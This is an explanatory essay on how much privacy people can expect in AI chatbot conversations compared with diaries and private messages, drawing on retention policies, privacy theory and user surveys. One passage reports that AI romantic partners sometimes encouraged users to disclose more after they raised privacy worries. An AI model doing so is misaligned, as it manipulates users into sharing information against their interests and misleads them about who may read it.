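# Privacy expectations for conversations with AI chatbots, compared with diaries and private messages

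## What happens to words typed into a chatbot, and what it means to expect privacy

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for work and study. Many also tell them the kind of worries, grudges and confessions that once went into a diary or a message to a close friend. The company that runs the chatbot (the provider) stores the user's prompts and the chatbot's replies as a chat log. The conversation's privacy depends on what happens to that log, and people disagree about how much of the protection given to diaries and private messages it should have.

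Someone could write "Some nights I think about setting fire to my boss's car" in a notebook, text it to a friend or type it into a chatbot. It may be a joke, a way of venting anger or the start of a plan, and a reader can't tell which from the words alone.

### Three copies of one sentence

The notebook copy exists in one place, so anyone who wants to read it, whether a spouse, a burglar or a police officer with a warrant, has to get to the paper. The author can destroy it by burning the page.

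A text message exists in at least two copies, one on each phone, and the sender controls only one of them. The phone carrier often keeps less than people assume. According to the telecoms blog POTs and PANs (2025), AT&T says it does not store the content of texts and Verizon says it stores the content for three to five days, though most carriers keep the metadata (who texted whom, and when) for longer. The texts that appear in court cases come from the phone of someone in the conversation.

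With end-to-end encryption, only the phones at either end can read a message. The company that carries it cannot, though the recipient still has a copy. Apple has always encrypted iMessage this way, according to Apple's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026), and in May 2026 Apple and Google began to extend the same protection to texts between iPhones and Android phones. A company that uses this encryption may have little to give investigators. When a grand jury in Washington demanded account data for 37 phone numbers, the messaging service Signal (2026) had nothing to supply for 31 of them. For the other six, it supplied what the subpoena asked for, which was when each account was created and when it last connected, but it had no messages to hand over.

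With the chatbot, the company in the middle is also the one at the other end.

| | Notebook | Text to a friend | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The author | The author and the friend; some carriers for a few days | The provider, on its servers; the author sees it through an account |
| Who can read it | Anyone who gets hold of the notebook | Both friends and anyone who gets into either phone; the company in the middle, if it stores the text without end-to-end encryption | The author, the provider's software, some of its staff and contractors, and anyone who gets into the account |
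| Who can pass it on | The author, or whoever finds it | Either friend; the company in the middle, if it has a readable copy | The author or the provider |
| How long it lasts | As long as the paper | Until both friends delete it | Commonly until the author deletes it, plus up to a month; longer after a safety flag, a staff review or a court order |
| Whether its author can destroy it | Yes | Only the author's own copy | Only by asking the provider, and with exceptions |

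### The path of a chat

When a user types a sentence into a chatbot's app or web page, the app usually sends other data with it. This may include account details, device identifiers and a rough location, all of which appear in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Unlike a notebook, which can be anonymous if its author leaves the cover blank, a chat is usually linked to an account.

The words have to be readable on the provider's server because the model cannot answer a prompt it cannot process. Encryption can protect them from outsiders on the way there, but it does not keep out the provider, whereas it would keep out a company that only carries a text between two friends.

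OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions that include security and legal obligations, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI began doing so in mid-May and told users on June 5. The duty ended that September, but OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) confirms that the company continued to hold some data from April to September. A consumer who typed and deleted a message in June 2025 had done everything the app allowed, but OpenAI still had a copy.

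The provider may also use the chat to train later models. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the May 2025 privacy policies of six large US developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most required users who objected to opt out, and some offered no way to do so. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from models already trained on it. The chat survives less fully in a model than in a stored log, because a trained model consists of numbers rather than text that an employee can open and read.

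Meanwhile, a safety classifier scans the conversation for signs of danger or a breach of the provider's rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes several tools for this, including classifiers, blocklists, AI models that reason about the content, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. The sentence about the car mentions arson and a target, so a flag is at least plausible. No person has to read the conversation for it to be flagged, but a flag can change how long the provider keeps the record. Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

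If a conversation is flagged, the provider's staff or contractors may read it. OpenAI has its reviewers look at the surrounding exchange and at patterns of behaviour over time, because software can miss intent. This is sensible but reduces privacy, since judging one remark fairly tends to mean reading many others. A reviewer who wants to know whether the user meant the remark about the car will need to read what came before and after it, perhaps about a humiliation at work, drinking or a marriage. Some providers also have people read a share of ordinary chats to improve the product. Google warns users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them.

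The last step is disclosure outside the company. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), the company gives user data to a government that requests it only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. Disclosure on the second ground, without a court order, is called emergency disclosure. A provider can also report a conversation to the police without being asked. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, call this "proactive referral" and point out that it reverses the usual order. With a warrant, suspicion comes before the search for evidence, whereas in a proactive referral the company first finds the conversation by its own criteria and then decides whether to report it. On its own, the example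 sentence fits the emergency ground poorly because it concerns a car, not a person. A reviewer might read it differently if it appeared next to a remark that the boss sleeps in the car.

### A chatbot on the user's own machine

Almost none of this path exists if the model runs on the user's own computer. Ollama, which makes software for running models at home, promises in its *Privacy Policy* that it neither collects nor has access to prompts and replies processed locally. Users can partly check this by disconnecting the computer from the internet and sending another prompt, as Real Python's *How to Run Large Language Models Locally With Ollama* recommends. The model still replies.

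In this set-up, the sentence about the car is again stored much as it would be in a notebook. Anyone with access to the computer may be able to find it, but there is no provider to scan it, review it or receive a subpoena for it, and its author can erase the file.

Running a chatbot at home requires suitable hardware and means accepting some loss of quality. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it cautioned that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. By May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best freely downloadable models were about four months behind the closed ones, but that figure includes models too big for a home computer. The privacy of a notebook is therefore available to people with the money and patience to set up such a system,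 but someone using a chatbot on a phone probably doesn't have it.

### Two meanings of "expect"

"I expect this to stay private" can express a predictive or a normative expectation. A predictive expectation is what a user believes will happen to their words, just as a commuter expects the train to come at nine. A normative expectation is what the user is entitled to have happen, whether or not it is likely. A host who expects guests to take off their shoes has this second kind of expectation, and still has it when a guest leaves them on.

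People's predictions about whether their words will stay private can differ from the privacy they are entitled to. A woman whose brother reads her notebook every week can predict that he will read tonight's entry, but he still shouldn't. A man who shouts about his boss's car in an empty car park may feel sure that nobody will hear, but he has no complaint against a passer-by who does. Chatbot users can be in either position. Someone who has read Google's warning will predict that a reviewer might see the chat, but that doesn't settle whether a reviewer should. Someone else may wrongly assume that no human ever reads these conversations, and that mistake doesn't show that the provider has wronged anybody.

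If a survey found that most users know the provider can read their chats, it would show what users predict, but it would not settle what privacy they are entitled to. If it did, a provider could take away that entitlement simply by announcing that it intended to.

What users know still matters, since someone who understands the terms and types anyway has arguably accepted them to some extent. But few users understand the terms. King and colleagues cite research showing that consumers rarely read privacy policies, and that reading them would take hundreds of hours.

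Influence also runs from norms to predictions. The privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, observes that the existence of a norm shapes what people expect, which is why a breach so often meets with anger or shame as well as surprise. A new technology has had little time to build up such norms. Cheon and colleagues are open about this. They start from the principle that a provider should use a conversation only to produce its replies and must justify anything more, and they describe that principle as a normative choice, not a norm that they observed among users. (American courts have a test of their own, the "reasonable expectation of privacy", for deciding when government access counts as a search.)

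### Privacy, confidentiality and privilege

People often say "confidentiality" or "privilege" when they mean privacy, but both terms are narrower. Confidentiality is a duty not to pass on information one has received. Privilege is a legal rule that keeps certain confidential communications, such as those with a lawyer, out of evidence.

The notebook can be private without being confidential, because it has no recipient who owes a duty to keep its contents secret. The text has a recipient, who owes an informal duty of confidentiality. If the friend forwards the message to the boss, that is a betrayal, though usually not a crime. The message is not privileged, so a court can order the friend to testify about it, even if the friend promised to keep it secret. If the writer had said the same thing to a psychotherapist in the United States, the therapist would owe a professional duty of confidentiality,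 with exceptions for serious danger, and privilege would generally keep the remark out of court.

Cheon and colleagues note that providers owe no such professional duty, though they do make promises. OpenAI, for instance, holds its reviewers to confidentiality requirements, but these restrain the employee who reads the chat and leave the company free to go to the police under its own policy. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege", VentureBeat reported. Privilege in the strict sense would limit what a court could hear, but it would not by itself stop the classifier from scanning the sentence about the car or a reviewer from reading it.

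### Contextual integrity

Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy is kept when information flows according to the legitimate norms of the setting in which someone shared it, and violated when a flow breaks those norms. Privacy in this sense is different from secrecy or control. The theory also replaces the everyday division of information into public and private, which treats anything a person has told someone as no longer private. People who tell a close friend about a troubled marriage keep their privacy until the friend tells others.

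The theory describes a flow of information using five parameters: the type of information, its subject (the person it is about), the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may move, such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "required by law". Nissenbaum holds that an account that omits any of the five is ambiguous. By that standard, arguments about chatbots are often ambiguous because they rely on only one parameter ("it was sensitive", or "the user agreed").

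In the text to a friend, the information type is a violent thought, the sender is the writer, and the subject is also the writer and, to a lesser extent, the boss. The recipient is the friend, and the transmission principle is that friends keep confidences. When the writer types the same sentence into a chatbot, the information type, sender and subject stay the same, but the recipient is now the provider, through its model. Under the baseline that Cheon and colleagues adopt, the transmission principle is now that the words are used to generate a reply.

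They then follow the chat through four more stages. At detection, the purpose becomes finding risks. At review, a person reads the words to decide whether to refer the chat. At referral, the police receive the conversation and may also get account information. If prosecutors then use the sentence in court, the purpose has changed from preventing harm to punishing someone. Each change creates a new flow of information that needs its own justification, so a provider that can justify scanning chats must still justify reporting them.

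Training on conversations fits the scheme awkwardly because the same company has the same words and only the use is different. One option is to include the purpose in the transmission principle, as Cheon and colleagues do. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has pressed for a separate parameter for use, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded by this.

A harder problem is that the theory relies on established norms. Nissenbaum presumes in their favour because they usually embody a settled compromise, but a new practice can override an old norm if it better serves the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Her main example is medicine, where patients who fear that their doctor will reveal what they say may lie or stay away, endangering other people's health as well as their own. But the purposes of medicine can also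 favour disclosure against a patient's wishes, as when public health officials need to trace a contagious disease.

For practices with no close precedent, she allows the evaluator to skip the comparison and weigh those three things directly. Someone still has to say what the setting is for. The person who types the sentence about the car may want comfort, help with a short story or advice on a grievance at work, sometimes all in one evening, and a diary, a friendship and a counselling room have different norms about who may receive those words.

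## Arguments for treating a chat as a diary, a message or neither

People often decide what a chat is for by comparing it with something older, arguing for example that if it is like a diary, it should have a diary's protection. The comparison helps only if the chat shares whatever makes diaries worth protecting, and the usual reasons for protecting a diary, a letter to a friend and a talk with a doctor differ.

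### Why the older forms have protection

A diary lets its writer think without an audience. The legal scholar Neil Richards calls this "intellectual privacy", the protection of the records people leave while they read, think and work out what they believe. He argues that free speech depends on it, because people need to develop ideas in private to have anything interesting to say in public. On this account, the harm can begin before anybody reads the diary, because a woman who suspects that her husband looks in it writes differently.

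A message has an audience from the start, so protecting it requires a different reason. The usual argument comes from Charles Fried and James Rachels, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the defenders of privacy as a condition of varied and meaningful relationships. Rachels argues that people maintain different relationships partly by telling different people different things. A man might tell his brother about his debts and his doctor about his drinking, and tell his colleagues about neither. If everyone knew everything about him, those relationships would become much more alike. Fried treats personal information as a kind of capital that people spend on friendship and love, and that has value because they don't share it with everyone.

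The philosopher Sissela Bok gives four arguments for confidentiality, which Lee summarises in *Four Arguments for Confidentiality*. The first three are that people need control over personal information, that they may legitimately share secrets as well as keep them, and that a promise of silence creates an obligation. The fourth is that secrecy by professionals in particular benefits individuals and society, because people who fear exposure may not seek help.

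Bok is also wary of the professions that invoke this argument. In *The Limits of Confidentiality* (1983), she observes that a duty of secrecy partly serves to reinforce a new profession's claim to professional status. In *Can Lawyers Be Trusted?* (1990), she puts a heavy burden of proof on any profession that wants exemption from common moral constraints. Sam Altman's call for an "AI privilege" deserves the same caution. It might well protect users, but it would also help OpenAI, which keeps receiving demands for their chats.

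### The chat as a diary

Suppose a woman types the sentence about her boss's car at one in the morning. She is writing to no other person, perhaps mainly to find out how angry she is. Twenty years ago she would have used a notebook. The psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones, in *The state can read your mind, we must act now to stop it*, argues that the law wrongly treats thinking as something that happens only inside the skull. He says people also think in crossed-out sentences, unsent emails and conversations with AI, and that in such cases "the expression can be the thinking." He wants the state to have no more power to read exploratory, unfinished typing than to reach into someone's head.

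In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known argument that a written record can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, in his notebook and goes there. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Otto's notebook guides his behaviour just as Inga's memory guides hers, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also held the belief before he looked it up, and that the notebook is part of his mind.

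If they are right, someone who reads the notebook is to some extent reading Otto's mind. The legal scholar Mala Chatterjee (2026), in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, would treat unauthorised access to such a record as a cognitive invasion, closer to compelled speech or self-incrimination than to an ordinary breach of privacy. The philosopher Orestis Palermos goes further in Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023) and considers absolute legal protection for this "mental data", though he concedes that extreme threats to public safety would complicate it.

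Most chats are unlike Otto's notebook, which qualifies as part of his mind because he always has it to hand, relies on it constantly and trusts its contents without checking. A user who keeps her medical history and plans in a chatbot and consults it every day comes fairly close. The woman who typed one angry sentence and never looked at it again does not, yet people most want to keep chats like hers private. Many paper diaries would also fail the test because their writers never reread them, but nobody thinks others are therefore free to read them. A diary deserves privacy whether or not it is part of anyone's mind, for the reasons Richards gives.

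A chatbot also answers, unlike a diary. McCarthy-Jones responds that Socrates, who thought by questioning other people, is a better model of thinking than Rodin's statue of a man thinking alone. He quotes the philosopher Agnes Callard, who calls solitary thinking a "solipsistic illusion". Palermos's test favours the chatbot, since he counts a device as part of the mind only if it and its user have an ongoing, two-way interaction. Clark himself now applies the idea to AI, and his *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) describes people as natural builders of hybrid thinking systems.

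The argument that dialogue is thinking applies too broadly, because it also covers a conversation with a friend in a pub, which a court can order the friend to repeat. Treating the chatbot as part of the user's mind could also make the user responsible for what it says. *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, 2024) describes a hypothetical recruiter, Janet, who relies so heavily on an AI system that it counts as part of her mind. When the system turns out to discriminate between candidates, Janet seems responsible, because the bias now belongs to her own thinking. By the same reasoning, if the chatbot answered the sentence about the car with a remark about petrol, a prosecutor could attribute the remark to the user, which few people who want chats to be private would welcome.

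A chatbot may also influence what a person writes. If a woman complains about her boss and the chatbot asks "What did he do to you?", she will probably write more about him, when she might otherwise have stopped. The log then mixes her thoughts with the chatbot's questions. This makes it less like a diary, but it is a weak reason to let other people read it. If anything, outsiders should be more cautious about treating the log as evidence of what she really thinks.

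It gives her another reason to care who holds the record. Clowes and colleagues describe an invented company, Mass Analytica, that stores people's notes and promises to anonymise them. Removing the names does not stop the company from using the notes to train a system that predicts which types of voter are open to influence, or from using that system to target some of the people who wrote them.

The objection from ownership is harder to answer. A diary kept in a rented flat still belongs to the tenant, so it can't matter much who owns the place where the text is kept. But a chatbot provider also has to process the words to produce a reply. Clowes and colleagues discuss a version of Otto whose notes sit in an online store, and a rule based on Palermos's work under which only Otto may look at them. They object that, in practice, the storage company would have to study how customers use their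 files to find out which ones belong to an extended mind. McCarthy-Jones's proposal has a similar problem, since someone would have to read what a user typed to see whether it was exploratory. A rule that covered every chat would avoid the sorting, but it would give a request for a pancake recipe the same protection as a private thought.

*Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* discusses a long-running dispute over whether privacy is a matter of control or of access. A user who sends a chatbot a message that nobody at the company reads has lost some privacy if privacy is control, but none if it is access, though people could still disagree about whether a safety classifier counts as a reader. Richards's reasoning gives some support to the control view, because the mere possibility of a reader can change what people write. The diary argument is therefore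 strongest against routine monitoring that users know about and can feel, and it does not depend on the claim that the log is part of the user's mind.

### The chat as a message

A chat is closer in form to a text conversation than to a diary, because the user sends messages and gets replies. Some users also compare the chatbot with the people they might have told instead. Participants interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) felt that AI companions were in one way safer than friends, because a companion has no link to the user's social circle and so can't gossip.

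That helps to explain why people confide in chatbots, but it also shows how far a chatbot is from being a friend. On Fried's account, a secret means something to a friend because the speaker could have withheld it, and sharing it brings the two closer. A chatbot gives up nothing by listening and will give the next user the same attention. Intimacy probably also needs more than scarce information, because people tell therapists things they would never tell their friends without the therapist becoming a friend.

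Rachels's argument still applies even if the woman had no relationship with the software, because it rests on her relationships with other people. She may have picked the chatbot so that her husband, her boss and her best friend wouldn't hear about the car. If the provider passes the sentence to any of them, she loses some of her power to decide what each of them knows. The message argument therefore gives her a good case against disclosure, but a weaker one against processing that stays inside the company.

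Human review places a chat somewhere between a diary and a message. A person who texts a friend chooses who will read the text, but a chatbot user chooses a product, and a contractor the user may never have considered could read the chat. One could argue that users accept this risk by not using a notebook, but they don't choose the contractor, and choosing a confidant in Fried's sense means choosing who will hear.

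A friend also knows things that the contractor, who reviews the chat with only the log and a policy, does not. The friend knows that she jokes about arson whenever the printer breaks, and can call her to ask whether this time is different. People tolerate leaving such judgements to friends partly because friends are well placed to make them.

### The chat as a consultation

The legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea of an information fiduciary fits the provider's position better. A fiduciary holds something valuable for another person and must handle it with care and loyalty, as a trustee does with money. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), Balkin points out that doctors, lawyers and accountants already have such duties over information. They may not use what clients tell them against the clients' interests, and a client can sue if they do. He argues that some online services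 should owe comparable duties, because people depend on them and have little choice but to trust them.

Balkin was writing about companies such as Facebook and Google, years before ChatGPT, but his criteria suit chatbots rather well. He considers what kind of service a company offers, what trust it engenders and how dependent its users become, regardless of the company's size. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump, an eviction notice or a violent thought is seeking advice from a system that seems to know more than she does, and she can't see what the provider does with her question. But Balkin warns against treating every service with a search function as a fiduciary, and that limit is hard to apply to a chatbot because people use it for both medical symptoms and recipes. A fiduciary duty would have to vary with the conversation or cover everything.

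A provider's duty needn't be as strict as a doctor's. Balkin expects the obligations to vary with the service. Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), suggest that full fiduciary law might make collecting data very costly, and that a duty of loyalty could demand less and still be substantial. At a minimum, loyalty would seem to forbid a provider from selling information about the woman's grudge to her employer. It wouldn't obviously forbid scanning, and it wouldn't settle whether the provider may call the police, since doctors and lawyers also owe loyalty but have exceptions for serious danger.

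Bok's practical argument is harder to apply to chatbots. If people avoid doctors who can't keep secrets, they should avoid chatbots too. But Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, describes hundreds of millions of people confiding in systems that "feel private but are governed by nothing resembling professional secrecy". Secrecy may matter less to people in need of help than Bok's argument assumes, or users may not have noticed that it is missing. If they haven't noticed, a few well-publicised reports to the police could change their behaviour quickly, and the argument for a duty of confidentiality is much stronger.

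Balkin's best-known critics, Khan and Pozen (2019), doubt that a company can be loyal in this way. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, they object that some of the platforms he has in mind rely on pervasive surveillance to make money. A company that sells targeted advertising profits from people's secrets, while a doctor usually doesn't. Directors also owe duties to shareholders, and Khan and Pozen argue that adding duties to users would put Facebook's directors in an "untenable position". They also fear that the fiduciary label would make people complacent about the platforms' power and lead lawmakers to give up on stronger regulation.

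Andrew Tuch defends Balkin in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021). In a shorter version for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, he warns that accepting the critics' arguments would undermine regulatory techniques commonly used elsewhere, especially in financial services. He seems to be right on the narrow point about directors. Laws often require companies to do things that cost their shareholders money, and a director does not betray anyone by obeying such a law.

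The worry about business models is more serious. A chatbot provider funded by subscriptions has less reason than Facebook to sell its users' attention, but it can still gain from training on their conversations. A duty of loyalty would protect users little if it allowed this without giving them a real choice, but requiring that choice would change how providers build their models, and they would presumably fight it. Calling providers fiduciaries therefore doesn't settle most of the argument, which is about what loyalty would require of them.

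### Whether a company can abolish privacy by announcement

The provider's published terms, which say that it may read the chats, are a problem for each of these comparisons. It isn't reasonable to expect secrecy from a company that has announced it may read everything. If privacy protects only reasonable expectations, then the user's chats aren't protected, and any company can remove its users' privacy by announcing that they have none.

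The circularity problem is that if legal protection depends on how much privacy people expect, governments could weaken it as easily as companies could, by telling people to expect less. The US Supreme Court addressed this in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a case about records of dialled phone numbers. The Court said that if the government announced on national television that it would enter homes without warrants, people might stop expecting privacy at home. It accepted that judges would then have to ask what protection people ought to have.

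One reply is that announcements change fewer people's expectations than the argument assumes, since most users never read them. That is true, but the reply makes privacy depend on ignorance. A user who read the terms would lose protection that someone who hadn't read them would keep, and everyone would lose a little more protection with each news story about chatbots.

A better reply is that the argument starts from what users predict the company will do and draws a conclusion about what they are entitled to expect. Users can learn from the announcement what the company will probably do, but being predictable doesn't give the company a right to do it, just as a brother who reads his sister's notebook every week doesn't gain a right to read it.

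This blocks the argument but doesn't explain where the entitlement to privacy comes from. The older reasons for privacy can help explain it, because people need to think alone, choose who knows what and seek help without fear, regardless of what the listener has announced.

Balkin proposes a way for the law to build on this. A provider's duties would come from its relationship with the user and would hold "even without an explicit contractual promise". Courts or legislatures would first decide which services have this kind of relationship, and users could then reasonably expect those services to keep their information from others. Because the expectation would follow from the duty, the company couldn't remove it by rewriting its terms. However, Balkin acknowledges that users might be able to waive some of these duties. If tapping "I agree" counted as a waiver, the notice would regain most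 of its effect.

Defenders of such notices are right that adults can make bargains about their own information. Some will happily let a company train on their questions about cooking in return for a free service, and no company could offer that bargain if notices counted for nothing. It seems fair to let a notice settle matters on which users reasonably differ and have a real choice, such as training or how long the provider keeps a log. It is much less plausible that a notice alone could permit uses that defeat the user's purpose in coming, though the line between the two will not be sharp. The woman also cannot agree on behalf of her boss and her husband, who may both appear in the log.

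Bok's argument about promises also suggests that a provider doesn't need a user's agreement to bind itself not to read her chats, because anyone who promises silence is giving up part of their own freedom. A provider that announces it may read her chats is trying to reduce what she can claim, and it needs more from her than a failure to object.

### Whether a confiding manner can bind the provider

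Providers communicate with users through the chat itself as well as through the terms. The chatbot may come across as a patient listener, asking the user how she slept and thanking her for being open. Christakis describes the mismatch with the terms: "The interface invites intimacy; the fine print reserves broad rights".

Suppose a company hires actors to befriend lonely customers in a café. The actors lean in, lower their voices and ask about the customers' marriages. A card beside the toilets explains that the company records all conversations. Although the card is accurate, most people would think the company had wronged its customers. It chose a manner that gets people to talk, could see that customers took this as a sign of discretion, and put the correction where few would look.

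I don't think a chatbot's friendliness alone creates a duty of confidentiality. Hairdressers are friendly too, and their customers know that what they say may be repeated. Chatbot users know that they are typing to software, and the provider may have made it warm because people like it that way or because a cold answer could hurt someone in distress.

These arguments have less force when the chatbot itself talks about privacy. The participants in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) all described their boundaries loosening as they grew closer to an AI partner. Some asked the partner directly about their privacy concerns, and in some cases it encouraged them to disclose more. People in love with a chatbot aren't typical users, and the study can't show how often this happens elsewhere. But encouragement to disclose more when a user asks about privacy is much closer to a promise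 than a kind tone is. If a bank clerk tells a customer that an account has no fees, the bank looks bad when it later points to a leaflet that lists them. A provider can object that its model makes mistakes and has no authority to make promises. But the user has nobody else to ask in the conversation, and the provider put the model there.

The resulting obligation is probably weaker than full confidentiality. A company that has created a false impression should either correct it where it arose or make it true. The provider could have the chatbot say, when a conversation turns confessional, that staff may read what the user writes. The woman who has just typed the sentence about the car might then close the app, and she might have needed to talk. A provider unwilling to risk that can choose to read less. It can't fairly let the chatbot keep drawing out confessions, leave the warning in the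 terms and then tell her that she should have known.

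## What users say they expect, from surveys and interviews

The woman who typed the sentence about her boss's car may have known that the provider's staff could read it, or she may never have thought about it. Surveys and interviews can show how common each case is and which uses of a chat people find acceptable, which is evidence of the norms that contextual integrity relies on. What the provider owes her is a separate question, because a majority can approve of a practice that wrongs a minority, and people sometimes put up with a practice only because they think nobody can stop it.

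### What users think happens to a chat

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 US ChatGPT users how far they agreed that their chatbot conversations would remain private. On a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), the average answer was 40. The standard deviation was 27.6, so a sizeable minority probably did expect privacy. When asked whether they generally trust websites, the same users averaged 44, which suggests that much of their doubt about chatbots is doubt about the internet. They came from an online panel with a higher proportion of men, Democrats and graduates than the US population.

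In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. They presented ten short scenarios and asked, among other things, whether each was possible and whether participants had heard of it before. 91% thought it possible that the developer's staff would read a user's chat history, but only 40% had heard of this. Similarly, 93% thought it possible that the authorities would use someone's chats as evidence in a criminal investigation, and 46% had heard of it. Apparently, most people can see that these things might happen when a researcher raises them, but many had not had them in mind while typing. A survey that asks only whether a practice is possible will therefore overstate how much users have considered it.

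Many US adults also don't know how their chats can be used. *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a DuckDuckGo survey of nearly 2,000 US adults, found that only 25% knew courts or police could subpoena AI chats, and 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo promotes its own chatbot as private, so it benefits from findings like these. The sample also included people who don't use AI. The 25% isn't directly comparable with the 46% in Britain, because knowing that chats can be subpoenaed is more specific than knowing that police can access them.

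Users also tend to misunderstand the privacy controls. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 76% expected that deleting their chat history would erase it immediately and permanently, though OpenAI, for example, does not promise this in its retention rules. More than a third thought that opting out of training would also remove what the model had already learned from their chats.

One of the British participants wrote, "I assume I have no protections other than safety in numbers". This participant still expected some privacy, because with so many users, anyone is unlikely to look at a particular person's chats. That is a fair guess about human readers, but a safety classifier can check every conversation.

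Other participants sounded resigned. The paper's title comes from one who felt that even people who avoid these apps get "hoovered up as a data point". That participant predicts very little privacy and plainly objects to it, so a provider would be wrong to treat such low predictions as consent.

### How a chat ranks beside texts, emails and other records

Tran and colleagues also asked participants to sort 14 kinds of personal information into "highly sensitive", "sensitive" and "not sensitive". Chatbot conversations were placed in one of the first two groups by 82% of participants, most of whom chose "sensitive". Chats ranked above the contents of emails and social media posts, but below texts, phone conversations, Social Security numbers, health information and a person's movements over time. Browsing history was the only item that did not differ statistically from chats.

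The researchers suggest that chats fall between communication that is formal or done for show, such as emails and social media posts, and more personal communication, such as texts and calls. What people use chatbots for may also explain part of the ranking. Nearly all participants (96%) used ChatGPT to search for information, so many may have pictured something like a search history when they answered.

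The question also asked for a single rating of all chatbot conversations. Someone whose log contains 200 questions about cooking and one remark about burning a car has to average them, which produces a rating that reveals little about how private the remark should be. Ratings of texts have the same problem, since many texts only tell someone that the sender is running late. Some people's most sensitive chat may be more sensitive than any text they have sent. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as a close friend, a parent or a doctor.

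Tran and colleagues don't include a diary among the items they discuss in their results, so the ranking mainly helps compare chats with messages and gives only an indirect hint about diaries. Browsing history, which ranked level with chats, is the kind of record that Richards's idea of intellectual privacy covers.

A sensitivity rating also covers only one of Nissenbaum's five parameters, the type of information. Americans regard their Social Security numbers as highly sensitive but still give them to their employers. To find out which flows of information people accept, researchers have to vary the other parameters too.

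### Whether the recipient and the purpose matter

In an experiment, Tran and colleagues wrote a short scenario about the sharing of the participant's own ChatGPT conversations. They left seven blanks in it: the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose, the conversations involved, the user's consent or awareness, anonymity, and the removal of identifying details. They filled the blanks at random from fixed lists, which allow about 10,000 combinations. One participant might read that an insurance company in the United States had received their conversations about health, for personalised advertising and without their knowledge. Another might read about a university researcher in the European Union who was studying the risks of AI and had asked first.

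Each participant read 30 scenarios and rated each from 0 to 100 on two scales, how appropriate the use was and how much it would concern them, which produced 9,000 judgements per scale. Because the blanks in each scenario were filled at random, the researchers could estimate how much each detail affected the ratings. Their statistical model also used a separate starting level for each participant, to account for some people disliking every kind of sharing.

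Each effect in the model is a change from a baseline scenario in which a US hospital receives all of the user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI. The user has consented in advance, and the conversations are anonymous and contain no identifying details. For this scenario, the model predicts ratings of 41.4 for appropriateness and 62.4 for concern. The table gives the estimated effects of some changes to the scenario, in points on the 100-point scale. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

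| Change to the baseline scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User does not know about the collection | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User knows about it, but nobody asked for consent | −0.4* | +0.2* |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1* |
| Government agency instead of a hospital | −0.2* | +0.7* |
| Fighting terrorism instead of improving AI | −1.4* | +0.5* |
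| Personalised advertising instead of improving AI | −0.7* | +0.1* |

Only the three factors that belong to the transmission principle had a detectable effect. These were consent or awareness, anonymity, and the removal of identifying details. With all three safeguards in place, the predicted appropriateness of sharing the chats was 41.4, still below the neutral point of 50. Without any of them it fell to 33.8, a small drop given that the ratings had a standard deviation of 31.

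Some of the paper's detailed findings are shaky. Its introduction and table of estimates list the removal of identifying details among the factors that improve appropriateness, but its discussion of the results mentions only consent and anonymity. The effect of anonymity is weaker than the printed p-value implies. Anonymity also overlaps with the removal of identifying details, yet the researchers varied the two independently. As a result, about half the scenarios described conversations that were "anonymised" but still contained identifying details, or that had those details removed but were not anonymised, and participants may not have known how to interpret them.

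Tran and colleagues conclude that participants cared most about being asked in advance and having personal information removed. Their estimates support a narrower claim about consent. Participants objected to collection without the user's knowledge, but they rated collection the user merely knew about almost the same as collection with consent. This gives some support to providers who think notice is enough, but participants read a plain sentence saying that the user knew, which is very different from a clause in terms of service that few people open.

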